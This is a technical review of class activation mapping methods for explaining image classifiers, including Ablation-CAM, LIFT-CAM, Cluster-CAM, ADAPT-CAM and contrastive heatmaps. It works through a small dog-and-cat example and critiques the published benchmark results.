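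Wang and colleagues' argument against gradients relies partly on the opposite assumption. They compared three channels on one photograph and found that the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which marked an animal's head, raised the score least when used as a mask. They call this "false confidence". But a Grad-CAM weight measures the effect of a channel's activation, while the masked score measures the effect of a region of the picture, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. In the example, the dog-face and fur masks both give a score of 2.5, although CAM weights the two channels 1 and 0.5.

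### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, measure the effect of the channel itself. The software runs the network once to get the class score yᶜ. It then sets all the values in one feature map to 0, runs the rest of the network, and records the new score yₖᶜ. After restoring that map, it does the same for the next one. The channel weight, as Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, restate it, is the fraction of the score that disappears:

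αₖᶜ = (yᶜ − yₖᶜ) / yᶜ

The weight is positive if switching off the channel lowers the score and negative if it raises it. These are the results for "dog", which has a score of 2.5:

| Channel switched off | New score | Channel weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cat face | 3 | −0.2 |
| Fur | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The heatmap's value is 0.8×8 + 0.4×4 = 8 on the dog and −0.2×4 + 0.4×4 = 0.8 on the cat. CAM's values were 10 and 0, so Ablation-CAM adds a faint highlight on the cat.

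The highlight appears because the method counts each channel's activation twice. In CAM's map, fur and cat face cancel exactly in the cat's cell because their class weights are equal and opposite. But fur is also active on the dog, which makes its mean twice as high as that of cat face. Switching it off therefore changes the score twice as much, and its Ablation-CAM weight is twice as large. The heatmap then multiplies this weight by the fur activation again. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer,

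αₖᶜ = (class weight of map k × mean of map k) / yᶜ

if there is no bias. Dividing each weight by the map's mean gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2, which are CAM's weights multiplied by 0.4, and the highlight on the cat disappears.

Dividing by the class score can cause a worse error. Suppose "cat" has a bias of −2, which lowers its score from 1 to −1. Switching off the cat-face map still lowers the score by 1, but dividing by −1 makes the map's weight negative. Every other weight also changes sign, so the heatmap for "cat" marks the dog. A program can avoid this by leaving out the division, since normalisation removes any positive constant factor.

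In a test on ImageNet, Desai and Ramaswamy kept the same number of pixels for each method and measured how far the network's confidence fell. With the top 30% of pixels on VGG-16, the average drop was 38.85% for Ablation-CAM and 43.36% for Grad-CAM. With the top 20% on ResNet-50, the drops were almost equal, at 31.01% and 31.70%. Desai and Ramaswamy had expected this because ResNet-50 has no extra fully connected layers in which the effect of removing a channel could differ from its gradient. The two heatmaps can still differ, as the example shows, but both rank the dog's cell highest, and this test selects pixels only by rank.

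### The cost for 2,048 channels

Score-CAM needs one forward pass to get the feature maps from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer and 2,048 more for the masked images, one for each channel. It needs another pass for the black image if the program uses the raw rise in score.

Ablation-CAM also needs 2,049 forward passes if the program reruns the whole network each time. But switching off a map in the target layer doesn't affect the layers before it, so the program can save their output and rerun only the later ones. In ResNet-50, these are average pooling and one linear layer. The fall in the score is then the channel's class weight multiplied by its mean activation, so the program needs no extra passes.

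*Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports that Score-CAM takes an average of 4.036 seconds per ImageNet heatmap, about 144 times as long as Grad-CAM's average of 0.028 seconds. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, reports that Score-CAM takes more than 32 hours to process all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM is therefore slow for a large study but tolerable for a single picture. Eshghi and colleagues describe some newer methods that reduce the number of passes by grouping similar channels.

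### Sharing the score with Shapley values

Switching off one channel at a time doesn't fully solve saturation. In the unit with a limit of 1, removing only the dog-face map leaves a sum of 2 from the fur map, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the fur map also leaves the output at 1. Ablation-CAM therefore gives both channels a weight of 0, as Grad-CAM does, although together they produce the whole output.

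Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over many starting points. Suppose all the channels are off and the program switches them on one by one in a random order, recording how much each one changes the class score. A channel's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φₖ = average of [score after switching on k − score just before]

For the limited unit, whichever channel comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each channel comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5. The channels' values always add up to the full score minus the score with every channel off.

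Jung and Oh used Shapley values as channel weights. The channels can be ordered in far too many ways to compute these values exactly, so they sampled orders at random. Their reference weights for VGG-16 used 10,000 orders of its 512 channels, or about five million evaluations per picture. Two such runs gave almost identical weights, but a single order was unreliable, especially on PASCAL VOC photographs.

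Their practical method, *LIFT-CAM*, needs only one backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, an existing method that compares the network's activations for the picture with those when every feature map is 0. At each ReLU, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the total change in output divided by the total change in input. In the limited unit, the sum rises from 0 to 4 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.25. Each channel has a mean of 2, so it gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the correct Shapley value.

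The match isn't always exact. The table adds the earlier unit that computes ReLU(mean of dog face − mean of cat face), which outputs 1 for the example picture.

| | Limited unit: dog face | Limited unit: fur | Difference unit: dog face | Difference unit: cat face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fall when switched off | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
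| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

Jung and Oh compared each method's weights with their sampled Shapley values using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional. On ImageNet, it was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. Grad-CAM's weights measure the effect per unit of activation, while a Shapley value measures the effect of the whole map. The two differ even in a linear network where Grad-CAM is exact, so its low similarity doesn't show that its weights are wrong.

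Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's slightly lower similarity to its weights not adding up to the score. That can't be the whole reason, because multiplying all the weights by a constant would change their sum but not the cosine similarity. Overlap between channels, as in the limited unit, is a more likely cause. For networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM both give the Shapley values, up to a constant factor.

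LIFT-CAM's main advantage over Ablation-CAM is speed, since their scores are close. On VGG-16, LIFT-CAM had an insertion area of 0.4712 and a deletion area of 0.0866, compared with 0.4685 and 0.0873 for Ablation-CAM. LIFT-CAM also had the lower average drop in all ten random samples of 1,000 images, but the means differed only slightly, at 27.94% and 28.17%.

Score-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the same insertion and deletion tests, with a lower insertion area (0.4345 compared with 0.4427) and a higher deletion area (0.1002 compared with 0.0891). Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on VGG-16, with insertion and deletion areas of 0.386 and 0.077 for Score-CAM and 0.357 and 0.089 for Grad-CAM. Both groups used random ImageNet pictures, so which method does better seems to depend on other details of the test.

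The ResNet-50 results raise another doubt because XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM had different average drops, 13.36% and 15.80%, although their formulas should produce the same heatmap in the last layer of this network. Something other than the formulas, perhaps the choice of layer or the software, must have affected the comparison. LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM both had an average drop of 13.21%.

Accurate Shapley values don't fix the double counting either. For "dog" in the four-cell example, they are 2, −0.5 and 1, which are 2.5 times Ablation-CAM's weights, so the normalised heatmap is the same and still faintly highlights the cat. Multiplying the values by the feature maps divides the score incorrectly among the cells, even though the values themselves divide it correctly among the channels.

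Cai avoids this by dividing the score among the cells. If we approximate the score using its gradient, a cell's Shapley value is its HiResCAM value before the ReLU, and the highlight on the cat disappears. Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order correction, but its average drop on ResNet-50 was 13.85%, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 13.84%.

### FD-CAM and the supposed trade-off

In *FD-CAM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that weights from score changes are more faithful, while weights from gradients distinguish classes better. Using VGG-16, they tested faithfulness on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and class discrimination with the pointing game on VOC 2007, where many pictures contain several classes.

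| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.4240 | 81.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.4233 | 81.91 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.4392 | 80.72 |
| LayerCAM | 0.4368 | 81.77 |
| Score-CAM | 0.4363 | 78.46 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4489 | 58.19 |
| FD-CAM | 0.4533 | 83.70 |

Ablation-CAM's results fit the argument, since it is the most faithful of the six older methods and by far the worst at the pointing game. Score-CAM's don't, because XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM beat it on both measures. Across the five older methods other than Ablation-CAM, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5, but that doesn't mean much with so few methods.

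Li and colleagues attribute the trade-off to some classes' low scores. If the network gives "cat" a very low score, switching off a channel may barely change that score. But normalisation removes any factor that all the weights share, so small changes don't necessarily spoil a heatmap. In the four-cell example, "cat" is the less probable class, yet Ablation-CAM's map for it separates the animals, with −4 on the dog and 8 on the cat. The sign reversal described above could also explain the 58.19%. It would affect classes with negative scores if the program used pre-softmax scores and divided by them, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

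To address the overlap between channels, FD-CAM first finds, for each channel, the 5% of channels with the most similar activations, or about 26 of the 512 in VGG-16. It measures how far the score falls when this group is turned off, and how high the score is when only this group is turned on. The score-based weight sₖ is the mean of these two numbers. This takes two passes per channel, or 4,096 for a layer of 2,048 channels.

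The software then rescales sₖ and Grad-CAM's weight gₖ to run from 0 to 1 across the channels and combines them:

αₖᶜ = gₖ × exp(sₖ) − 0.5

Rescaling erases the weights' original signs, so a channel counts against the class only if its weight is negative after 0.5 is subtracted. The channel with the lowest Grad-CAM weight always gets −0.5, even if its original weight was positive.

Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of FD-CAM. When they switched off single channels and didn't use the switch-on score, insertion minus deletion fell to 0.4176, lower than for Grad-CAM or Ablation-CAM alone, so combining the two kinds of weight was not enough to improve faithfulness. Grouping the channels raised the figure to 0.4376, and adding the switch-on score raised it to 0.4533.

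The constant matters about as much. Without it, FD-CAM reached only 0.4393, again below Ablation-CAM. Subtracting 0.5 from every weight is the same as subtracting a multiple of the averaged map from the heatmap, so part of FD-CAM's gain comes from removing activation that all classes share. Removing it might also help FD-CAM distinguish classes, but Li and colleagues tested the components only with insertion and deletion, so it is unclear whether the gradients, the grouping or the constant produced its 83.70% in the pointing game.

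## Keeping only the channels that matter for a class

CAM and Grad-CAM use every channel of the target layer, although many of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels probably have little to do with any one class. Some methods therefore keep the channels that seem to matter for the target class and discard or fade the rest.

Discarding a channel is the same as giving it a weight of 0, so selection is a kind of weighting. But it also assumes that a fairly small set of channels accounts for the class.

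### The top k channels

The simplest rule is to rank the channels by weight and keep the k highest, with the same k for every picture. In the four-cell example, this gives the following heatmaps for "dog":

| Channels kept | Dog's cell | Cat's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Dog face (k = 1) | 8 | 0 |
| Dog face and fur (k = 2) | 10 | 2 |
| All three (k = 3) | 10 | 0 |

With k = 2, the cat appears in the dog's heatmap because the rule has discarded the cat-face channel, the only one with a negative weight. Top-k selection by weight always discards the evidence against a class first. Ranking by absolute weight could keep that evidence, although here the cat-face and fur channels would tie for second place.

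A threshold lets the number of channels kept vary from picture to picture. *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (2019) describes a method that multiplies the activations by the weights of the predicted class, rescales the products to the range 0 to 1, and keeps the features whose values exceed a threshold. The threshold has to work both for classes that look alike, whose values lie close together, and for classes that are easy to tell apart, whose values are more spread out.

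Another option is to select channels by the sign of their effect on the class probability. One of the weightings in *Poly-CAM* (2022) hides the region where a channel is active and measures how far the probability of the class falls. If the probability rises instead, the channel gets a weight of 0. In the example, hiding the cat raises the probability of "dog", so the cat-face channel gets a weight of 0. Hiding both animals lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.5, so the fur channel stays. In the resulting heatmap, the cat is a fifth as bright as the dog.

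### Cluster-CAM

Feng, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-CAM*, first sort the feature maps into groups of similar maps and average each group. They then use each average as a mask on the picture, much as Score-CAM does with single maps, and record the class score. The heatmap uses only two of the groups:

heatmap = β × (highest-scoring average) − (1 − β) × (lowest-scoring average)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The method discards all the other groups.

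This makes it much faster than Score-CAM. On VGG-16 with six groups, a heatmap took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.65 for Score-CAM and 0.08 for Grad-CAM.

If each channel in the four-cell example is its own group, the picture masked by the cat-face map scores 1.5 for "cat", the one masked by the fur map scores 1, and the one masked by the dog-face map scores −0.5. With β = 0.5, the heatmap is −4 on the dog and 2 on the cat, so it separates the animals well. But the method discards the fur channel, which contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the score for "cat", as much as the cat-face channel does.

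Subtracting the lowest-scoring group keeps some evidence against the class, but a low score can have another cause. In a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey, the highest-scoring group marked the forehead and the lowest-scoring group marked the face. Feng and colleagues conclude that the face counts against "guenon", since a black face is typical of langurs. But the group may have scored lowest only because its mask hid the forehead. Covering only the face and checking whether the score rises would help settle this.

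On the ImageNet validation images, Cluster-CAM had an average drop of 11.60% with VGG-16, compared with 12.21% for Score-CAM and 17.94% for Grad-CAM. SC-SM CAM, an earlier method by the same team, also groups similar channels but merges the groups without selecting any, and its average drop was 17.52%. Feng and colleagues attribute its poor result to the lack of selection. They may be right, but SC-SM CAM also differs from Cluster-CAM in that it was designed for radar images and multiplies the feature maps by the input image.

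The heatmaps also depend on the number of groups. Feng and colleagues tried two to eight and found that the best number varied with the network and the object. They recommend adjusting it carefully for each kind of object. This is risky because a user who adjusts the number until the heatmap looks right will tend to get one that confirms what they expected.

### CF-CAM

*CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) selects channels without using the class. It measures the strength of each feature map by the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and keeps the strongest quarter. It then applies DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups, to the rest and discards any maps outside these groups as noise.

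The method uses the target class only after selecting the channels, through the gradients, so it selects the same channels for "dog" and "cat". In the four-cell example, the strengths are 8 for dog face, 5.7 for fur and 4 for cat face, so the cat-face channel is the least likely of the three to be selected, even when the target class is "cat".

The weights may also contain little information about the class. The published formula applies a softmax to the weights of the clustered channels and then takes the exponential of each result. The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so with hundreds of channels nearly all of them are close to 0 and their exponentials are close to 1. For the strongest channels, the formula appears to use the exponential of the mean gradient. In ResNet-50 this gradient is the class weight divided by 49, which is usually close to 0, so its exponential is also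 close to 1. As published, then, CF-CAM should come close to a plain average of the channels it keeps. If it treated all three channels of the example as strong, its heatmap for "cat" would be 3.5 on the dog and 2.9 on the cat.

This would help explain why CF-CAM's heatmaps changed less than those of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a smoothed version of Grad-CAM++ when He and colleagues added random noise to the gradients. An averaged activation map wouldn't change at all in this test, because it uses no gradients.

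He and colleagues tested CF-CAM on a ResNet-50 that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using about 66 images, a tenth of the 662 in the collection. They report an average drop of 26.97% in one table and 26.47% elsewhere, compared with 27.11% for Ablation-CAM. When they replaced DBSCAN with K-means, which assigns every channel to a group and so discards none, the average drop was 27.07%. Depending on which figure is right, discarding the "noise" channels lowered the average drop by either 0.1 or 0.6 percentage points, which is very little for so few images.

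Applying DBSCAN to all the channels, including the strongest, greatly worsened the average drop, to 33.19%. Strong maps lie far from other maps because their values are large, so DBSCAN may have discarded many of them as noise.

### ADAPT-CAM

Sahar, Madni and colleagues proposed ADAPT-CAM in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. For each image, it chooses how many channels to emphasise and fades the others gradually.

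The method first ranks the channels. For every cell of a channel, it multiplies three numbers:

- the gradient of the target class's probability, with negative values set to 0
- the local contrast, which is how far the activation differs from those in the surrounding cells
- a factor between 0 and 1, which is the same for the whole channel and lower if the gradient changes quickly as the activations change, since such a gradient is a less reliable guide

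The sum over the cells is the channel's importance. The method drops channels with an importance of 0 and sorts the rest from highest to lowest.

It then adds up the importances in that order and plots the running total against the rank. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. To find the bend, or knee, the method draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and takes the rank at which the curve is farthest from the line. This rank is K. The channel at rank r is then multiplied by

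decay factor = exp(−(r − 1) / K)

Suppose six channels have the shares of total importance listed below. The curve is farthest above the line at rank 2, so K = 2.

| Rank | Share (%) | Running total (%) | Straight line (%) | Decay factor | Final weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 68.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 0.61 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 89 | 70 | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 94 | 80 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
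| 5 | 4 | 98 | 90 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The final weight is the share multiplied by the decay factor and rescaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the original feature maps, slightly blurred.

Channels ranked past the knee, K, still contribute, but progressively less. On ResNet-50, K averaged 219 over 200 ImageNet pictures, or about 11% of the channels. With K = 219, the decay factor is 0.37 at the knee, 0.14 at rank 438 and about 0.01 at rank 1,000.

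ADAPT-CAM completely removes channels whose gradients are never positive. In the four-cell example, raising the fur activation raises both class scores equally, so the probability of "dog" doesn't change and the fur channel's gradient is 0. The cat-face channel's gradient is negative, so only the dog-face channel remains. This gives a clean heatmap of the dog but leaves out the fur, although fur adds 1 to the score for "dog".

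### How much the selection contributes

On 500 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, ADAPT-CAM had an average drop of 19.1%, compared with 54.1% for Grad-CAM. The areas under the insertion curve were much closer, at 0.530 and 0.508, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.013. Since insertion depends only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels, the two methods may differ more in how brightly they mark a region than in which regions they rank highest.

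To test the parts of the method, Sahar and colleagues removed or changed one at a time, using DenseNet-121 and 250 pictures.

| Version | Average drop (%) | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.92 | 0.674 |
| Hard cut-off instead of gradual decay | 13.19 | 0.645 |
| No channel selection | 16.16 | 0.636 |
| No curvature factor | 17.48 | 0.624 |
| No local contrast | 18.46 | 0.644 |

Both ways of selecting channels help. Gradually fading the weaker channels lowers the average drop by 5.2 points, and deleting them with a hard cut-off lowers it by 3.0. But leaving out the local contrast or the curvature factor raises the average drop by more than either method lowers it.

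Selection also seems to account for only a small part of ADAPT-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's average drop on DenseNet-121 was 52.8% in the main test, and ADAPT-CAM's is far lower even without selection. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of pictures. The full method's average drop was 16.8% on the 500 pictures of the main test and 10.9% on these 250, a difference slightly larger than the effect of selection.

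The version without selection probably still discards every channel that counts against the class, because the importance formula sets negative gradients to 0. No version adds the ranking and decay to plain Grad-CAM, so the effect of selection by itself is unknown.

### Does a class have its own channels?

A channel is class-selective if it is much more active for one class than for the others. A common measure is

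selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the channel's mean activation for its favourite class and b its mean activation over all other classes. It is 0 for a channel that responds equally to everything and 1 for a channel that responds to a single class.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues removed units or feature maps from trained networks and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing selective ones did little or no more damage than removing unselective ones, although it should do more if classes depended on their own channels. For small networks that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective maps did no more damage than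 removing others.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what one class needs, so this evidence against channel selection is weaker than it looks. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing a channel could destroy the network's ability to recognise one of them while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at the classes separately. Removing a unit that was selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy, but removing one unit tended to do significant damage to a subset of the classes. Selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of how much a unit mattered to a particular class. This class-level result is more relevant to heatmaps because a class map explains one class.

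Both experiments removed single units, which can be misleading if several units have the same function. In the extreme case from the previous section, where the output is limited to 1, removing either channel alone changes nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain why such studies disagree. It cites one study that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but, when it removed units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

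How well a channel's selectivity predicts its importance may also depend on the layer. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) describes a link between the two that is strong in shallow layers and fades in deeper ones. Most heatmaps use the last convolutional layer, where, by this account, selectivity would be the least reliable guide to importance.

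Each class therefore depends more on some channels than on others, but classes also share channels. In the four-cell example, the fur channel responds equally to dogs and cats, so a rule that keeps only selective channels would discard it even though it contributes to both scores.

### Channels that detect several things

Selection also assumes that each channel detects one kind of thing, which is false for many channels, including the VGG-16 channel that responded to one bird's tail and another bird's head. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has channels by using overlapping combinations of channels.

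Suppose the cat-face filter also responds to bicycle wheels. In a photograph of a cat next to a bicycle, the class map for "cat" would mark the wheel too. The map is faithful, because the wheel does raise the score for "cat", but the viewer can't tell why the wheel is marked. Channel selection can't separate the face from the wheel, because it has to keep or discard the whole channel.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to split such channels. They trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of human neurons, some from healthy people and some with one of three mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. Its feature maps mixed different parts of the cell, for example responding to both mitochondria and lysosomes.

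They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these maps. At each location, it approximates the network's 512 activations using a few patterns from a learned collection of several thousand. A penalty during training keeps the number of active patterns low. Each pattern has its own map, and some of the new maps marked a single structure, such as the envelope around the nucleus.

Park and colleagues report significantly more class-specific maps from the autoencoder than from the original network. They counted a map as specific to a mutation if its activation differed from its activation in healthy cells by a factor of about 1.5 or more. A plain count would favour the autoencoder because it had 3,866 maps in use, compared with the network's 512. The criterion also measures only how active a map is for each class, and a map can be more active for a class without affecting the network's decision,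 as in the studies of selective units.

The cleaner maps also lose information. In the version Park and colleagues used to interpret the maps, the rebuilt activations missed 72% of the variance in the originals. A simple classifier trained on the autoencoder's output still reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the original network, so most of the information about the classes survived. But a heatmap made from these maps would explain the rebuilt activations, which differ considerably from the ones the network used. The experiment covers one specialised network, and it is unclear whether the results would apply to photographs.

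In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells, whatever each filter detects, as long as all the channels are kept. Park and colleagues argue that mixed channels undermine Grad-CAM. Mixed channels are harder to interpret individually, but they don't affect this division.

### Evidence spread over many weak channels

Suppose that 200 of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels each add 0.02 to a class score, and the other 1,848 each add 0.005. The strong channels add 4 in total and the weak ones 9.2, or 70% of the score. Keeping only the top 200 channels would discard that 70%. If ADAPT-CAM's importances had the same proportions, the knee would fall at rank 200, and the decay would cut the weak channels' share of the weights from 70% to 13%. If the strong channels detected the dog's face and the weak ones its fur, legs and surroundings, the heatmap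 would shrink to the face and suggest that the rest had not affected the score.

A user can check for this by setting the discarded channels to 0 inside the network and recomputing the scores. In the four-cell example, keeping only the dog-face channel lowers the score for "dog" from 2.5 to 2, so that channel accounts for most of the score. The check should use scores rather than probabilities, because the probability of a class can rise even when its score falls. Here, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.82 to 0.95 because the score for "cat" falls further, from 1 to −1.

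## Heatmaps that contrast one class with another

A class map explains a single score, but the network's answer depends on how that score compares with the others. With two classes, the softmax formula can be rewritten to show this:

probability of "dog" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of "dog" − score of "cat")))

In the example, the difference is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Scores of 102.5 and 101 would also give 0.82.

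Contrastive methods explain the difference between two classes' scores. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?" *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already applied the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network to the pixels. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary method marked both animals whichever class it explained, while the contrastive version marked only the animal of that class.

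### The same probabilities from different heatmaps

As shown earlier, adding 1 to every channel weight of every class changes the class maps but not the probabilities. The same happens if we add any other list of numbers, v, to the channel weights of every class:

new map for class c = old map for class c + Σₖ vₖ × Aₖ

The table shows what happens if we add 3 to the cat-face weight for both "dog" and "cat".

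| | Dog's cell | Cat's cell | Mean over four cells (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog map, original network | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Dog map, altered network | 10 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Cat map, original network | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| Cat map, altered network | −2 | 18 | 4 |
| Dog map minus cat map, either network | 12 | −6 | 1.5 |

The altered network makes exactly the same predictions, yet its heatmap for "dog" is brightest on the cat. CAM correctly divides the score of 5.5 among the cells, but 3 of those points have no effect on the probabilities. Only the difference between the two maps is the same in both networks.

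Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same point about gradients with respect to the pixels. Adding the same function of the image to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, but it adds that function's gradient to every score's gradient. They conclude that scores and their gradients are meaningless on their own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, confirmed on a VGG19 that Grad-CAM's heatmaps can change while every probability stays the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could, in principle, produce networks with the same probabilities but different heatmaps.

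Score gradients can be arbitrary, yet they usually mark something sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a network's scores also contain an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. The gradients became more informative when they trained networks so that this model fitted real pictures better, and less informative when they made the fit worse.

For the final linear layer there is a simpler reason. In each step of plain gradient descent on one picture, the weight of channel k for class c changes in proportion to

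(1 if c is the correct class, otherwise 0, minus the probability of c) × mean of map k

The probabilities add up to 1, so these changes add up to 0 over the classes and leave a channel's total weight across all classes unchanged. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls this total towards 0. A network trained this way should therefore have little weight that all its classes share, although adding the same weight to every class would not change its predictions. Methods such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, can be an exception because their changes need not add up to 0.

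### Which rival to subtract

Subtracting the mean weight of the other classes leaves the normalised heatmap for class c unchanged if each channel's weights add up to 0 over the C classes. In that case, the mean weight of the other classes for channel k is −wₖᶜ / (C − 1). Subtracting it multiplies every weight of class c by C / (C − 1), and normalisation removes this factor. The same applies to Grad-CAM, because gradients further back in the network depend linearly on the final weights.

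Experiments support this. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, subtracted the mean over all the other classes from Grad-CAM maps for 200 bird species and got almost the same maps. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, also report that their version with the mean can reproduce Grad-CAM's heatmaps on ordinary networks. They consider this an advantage, but a heatmap that matches Grad-CAM's can't separate two classes any better than Grad-CAM does.

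The evidence that makes class heatmaps look alike is mostly shared by a few similar classes. For example, two species of finch both have beaks and feathers, which most other ImageNet classes lack. To remove this shared evidence from one finch's heatmap, a method has to subtract the evidence for the other finch.

The simplest choice is to subtract the highest-scoring rival. Piland and colleagues also offer a version that includes all the rivals but gives most weight to the strongest. Apart from a constant, it explains the log-odds of the class:

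log [pᶜ / (1 − pᶜ)] = score of c − log Σⱼ exp(score of j)

where pᶜ is the probability of c and j runs over the other classes. Its gradient subtracts each rival's gradient in proportion to that rival's share of the remaining probability. If "dog" has a probability of 0.5 and "wolf" 0.4, "wolf" gets a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Wang and Wang proposed the same weighting in 2022, in the paper that Eriksson and colleagues re-tested. Anyone can get this heatmap by running Grad-CAM on the probability instead of the score, because the two gradients differ only by the factor pᶜ(1 − pᶜ).

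Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted contrast on a VGG-16 that recognises bird species, using pictures where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They left out Grad-CAM's ReLU so the maps had both positive and negative regions. They then kept only one kind of region, blurred the rest and measured the probability of each species relative to the top two. Both methods kept the same number of pixels.

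| Region kept | Relative probability before | After, Grad-CAM | After, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the first species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for the first species | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second species | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the last two rows, keeping the regions Grad-CAM marked as evidence for the second species still left the first one ahead, and keeping those it marked as evidence against the second species raised that species' relative probability. The contrastive map gave the expected result in both cases. It had an advantage, though, because the test measures a difference between two scores, which is very nearly what the contrastive map explains.

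### Do two classes get different heatmaps?

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer measured the problem on a larger scale in *CASE*. They drew one heatmap for each of a network's two most probable classes and took the top 5% of pixels in each. The agreement is the share of those pixels that the two heatmaps have in common. An averaged activation map would always score 100%, while two random heatmaps would score about 5%.

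They sampled 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset and kept the ones that the network had classified correctly. A method passed if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares a set of measurements with a fixed value, found the median agreement to be significantly below 50%. These are the results for networks trained on ImageNet:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
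|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Williamson and colleagues propose a contrastive method called CASE. It was the only method to pass on all four networks, while Grad-CAM failed on three.

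A pass is a fairly weak result, because a method can pass even when its two heatmaps share almost half of their top pixels. With so many pictures, even a median slightly below 50% can be significant. Noise also makes a pass more likely, because it makes the two heatmaps differ. Williamson and colleagues note that some of Score-CAM's explanations were identical or missing, so its three passes may not mean that it found separate evidence for each class.

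Using 5% also makes the test coarse. On a 7×7 grid, 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, so the test measures little more than the heatmap's peak. Two maps with the same peak would agree closely even if one covered the head and the other the whole body.

### Should similar classes share a heatmap?

The class a network ranks second is often similar to the one it ranks first. The example pictures in *CASE* include a green lizard whose second-ranked class was "American chameleon" and a valley whose second-ranked class was "cliff". If a picture contains one lizard, its head and scales may be good evidence for both species. Accurate heatmaps of the two scores should then mark the same place.

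Grad-CAM's failure on ResNet-50 illustrates this. At the layer before this network's pooling step, Grad-CAM divides each score exactly among the cells, so if the two classes' heatmaps match there, their scores draw on the same cells. The failure means Grad-CAM can't show why the network preferred one class, but it isn't evidence that the heatmaps misrepresent the scores.

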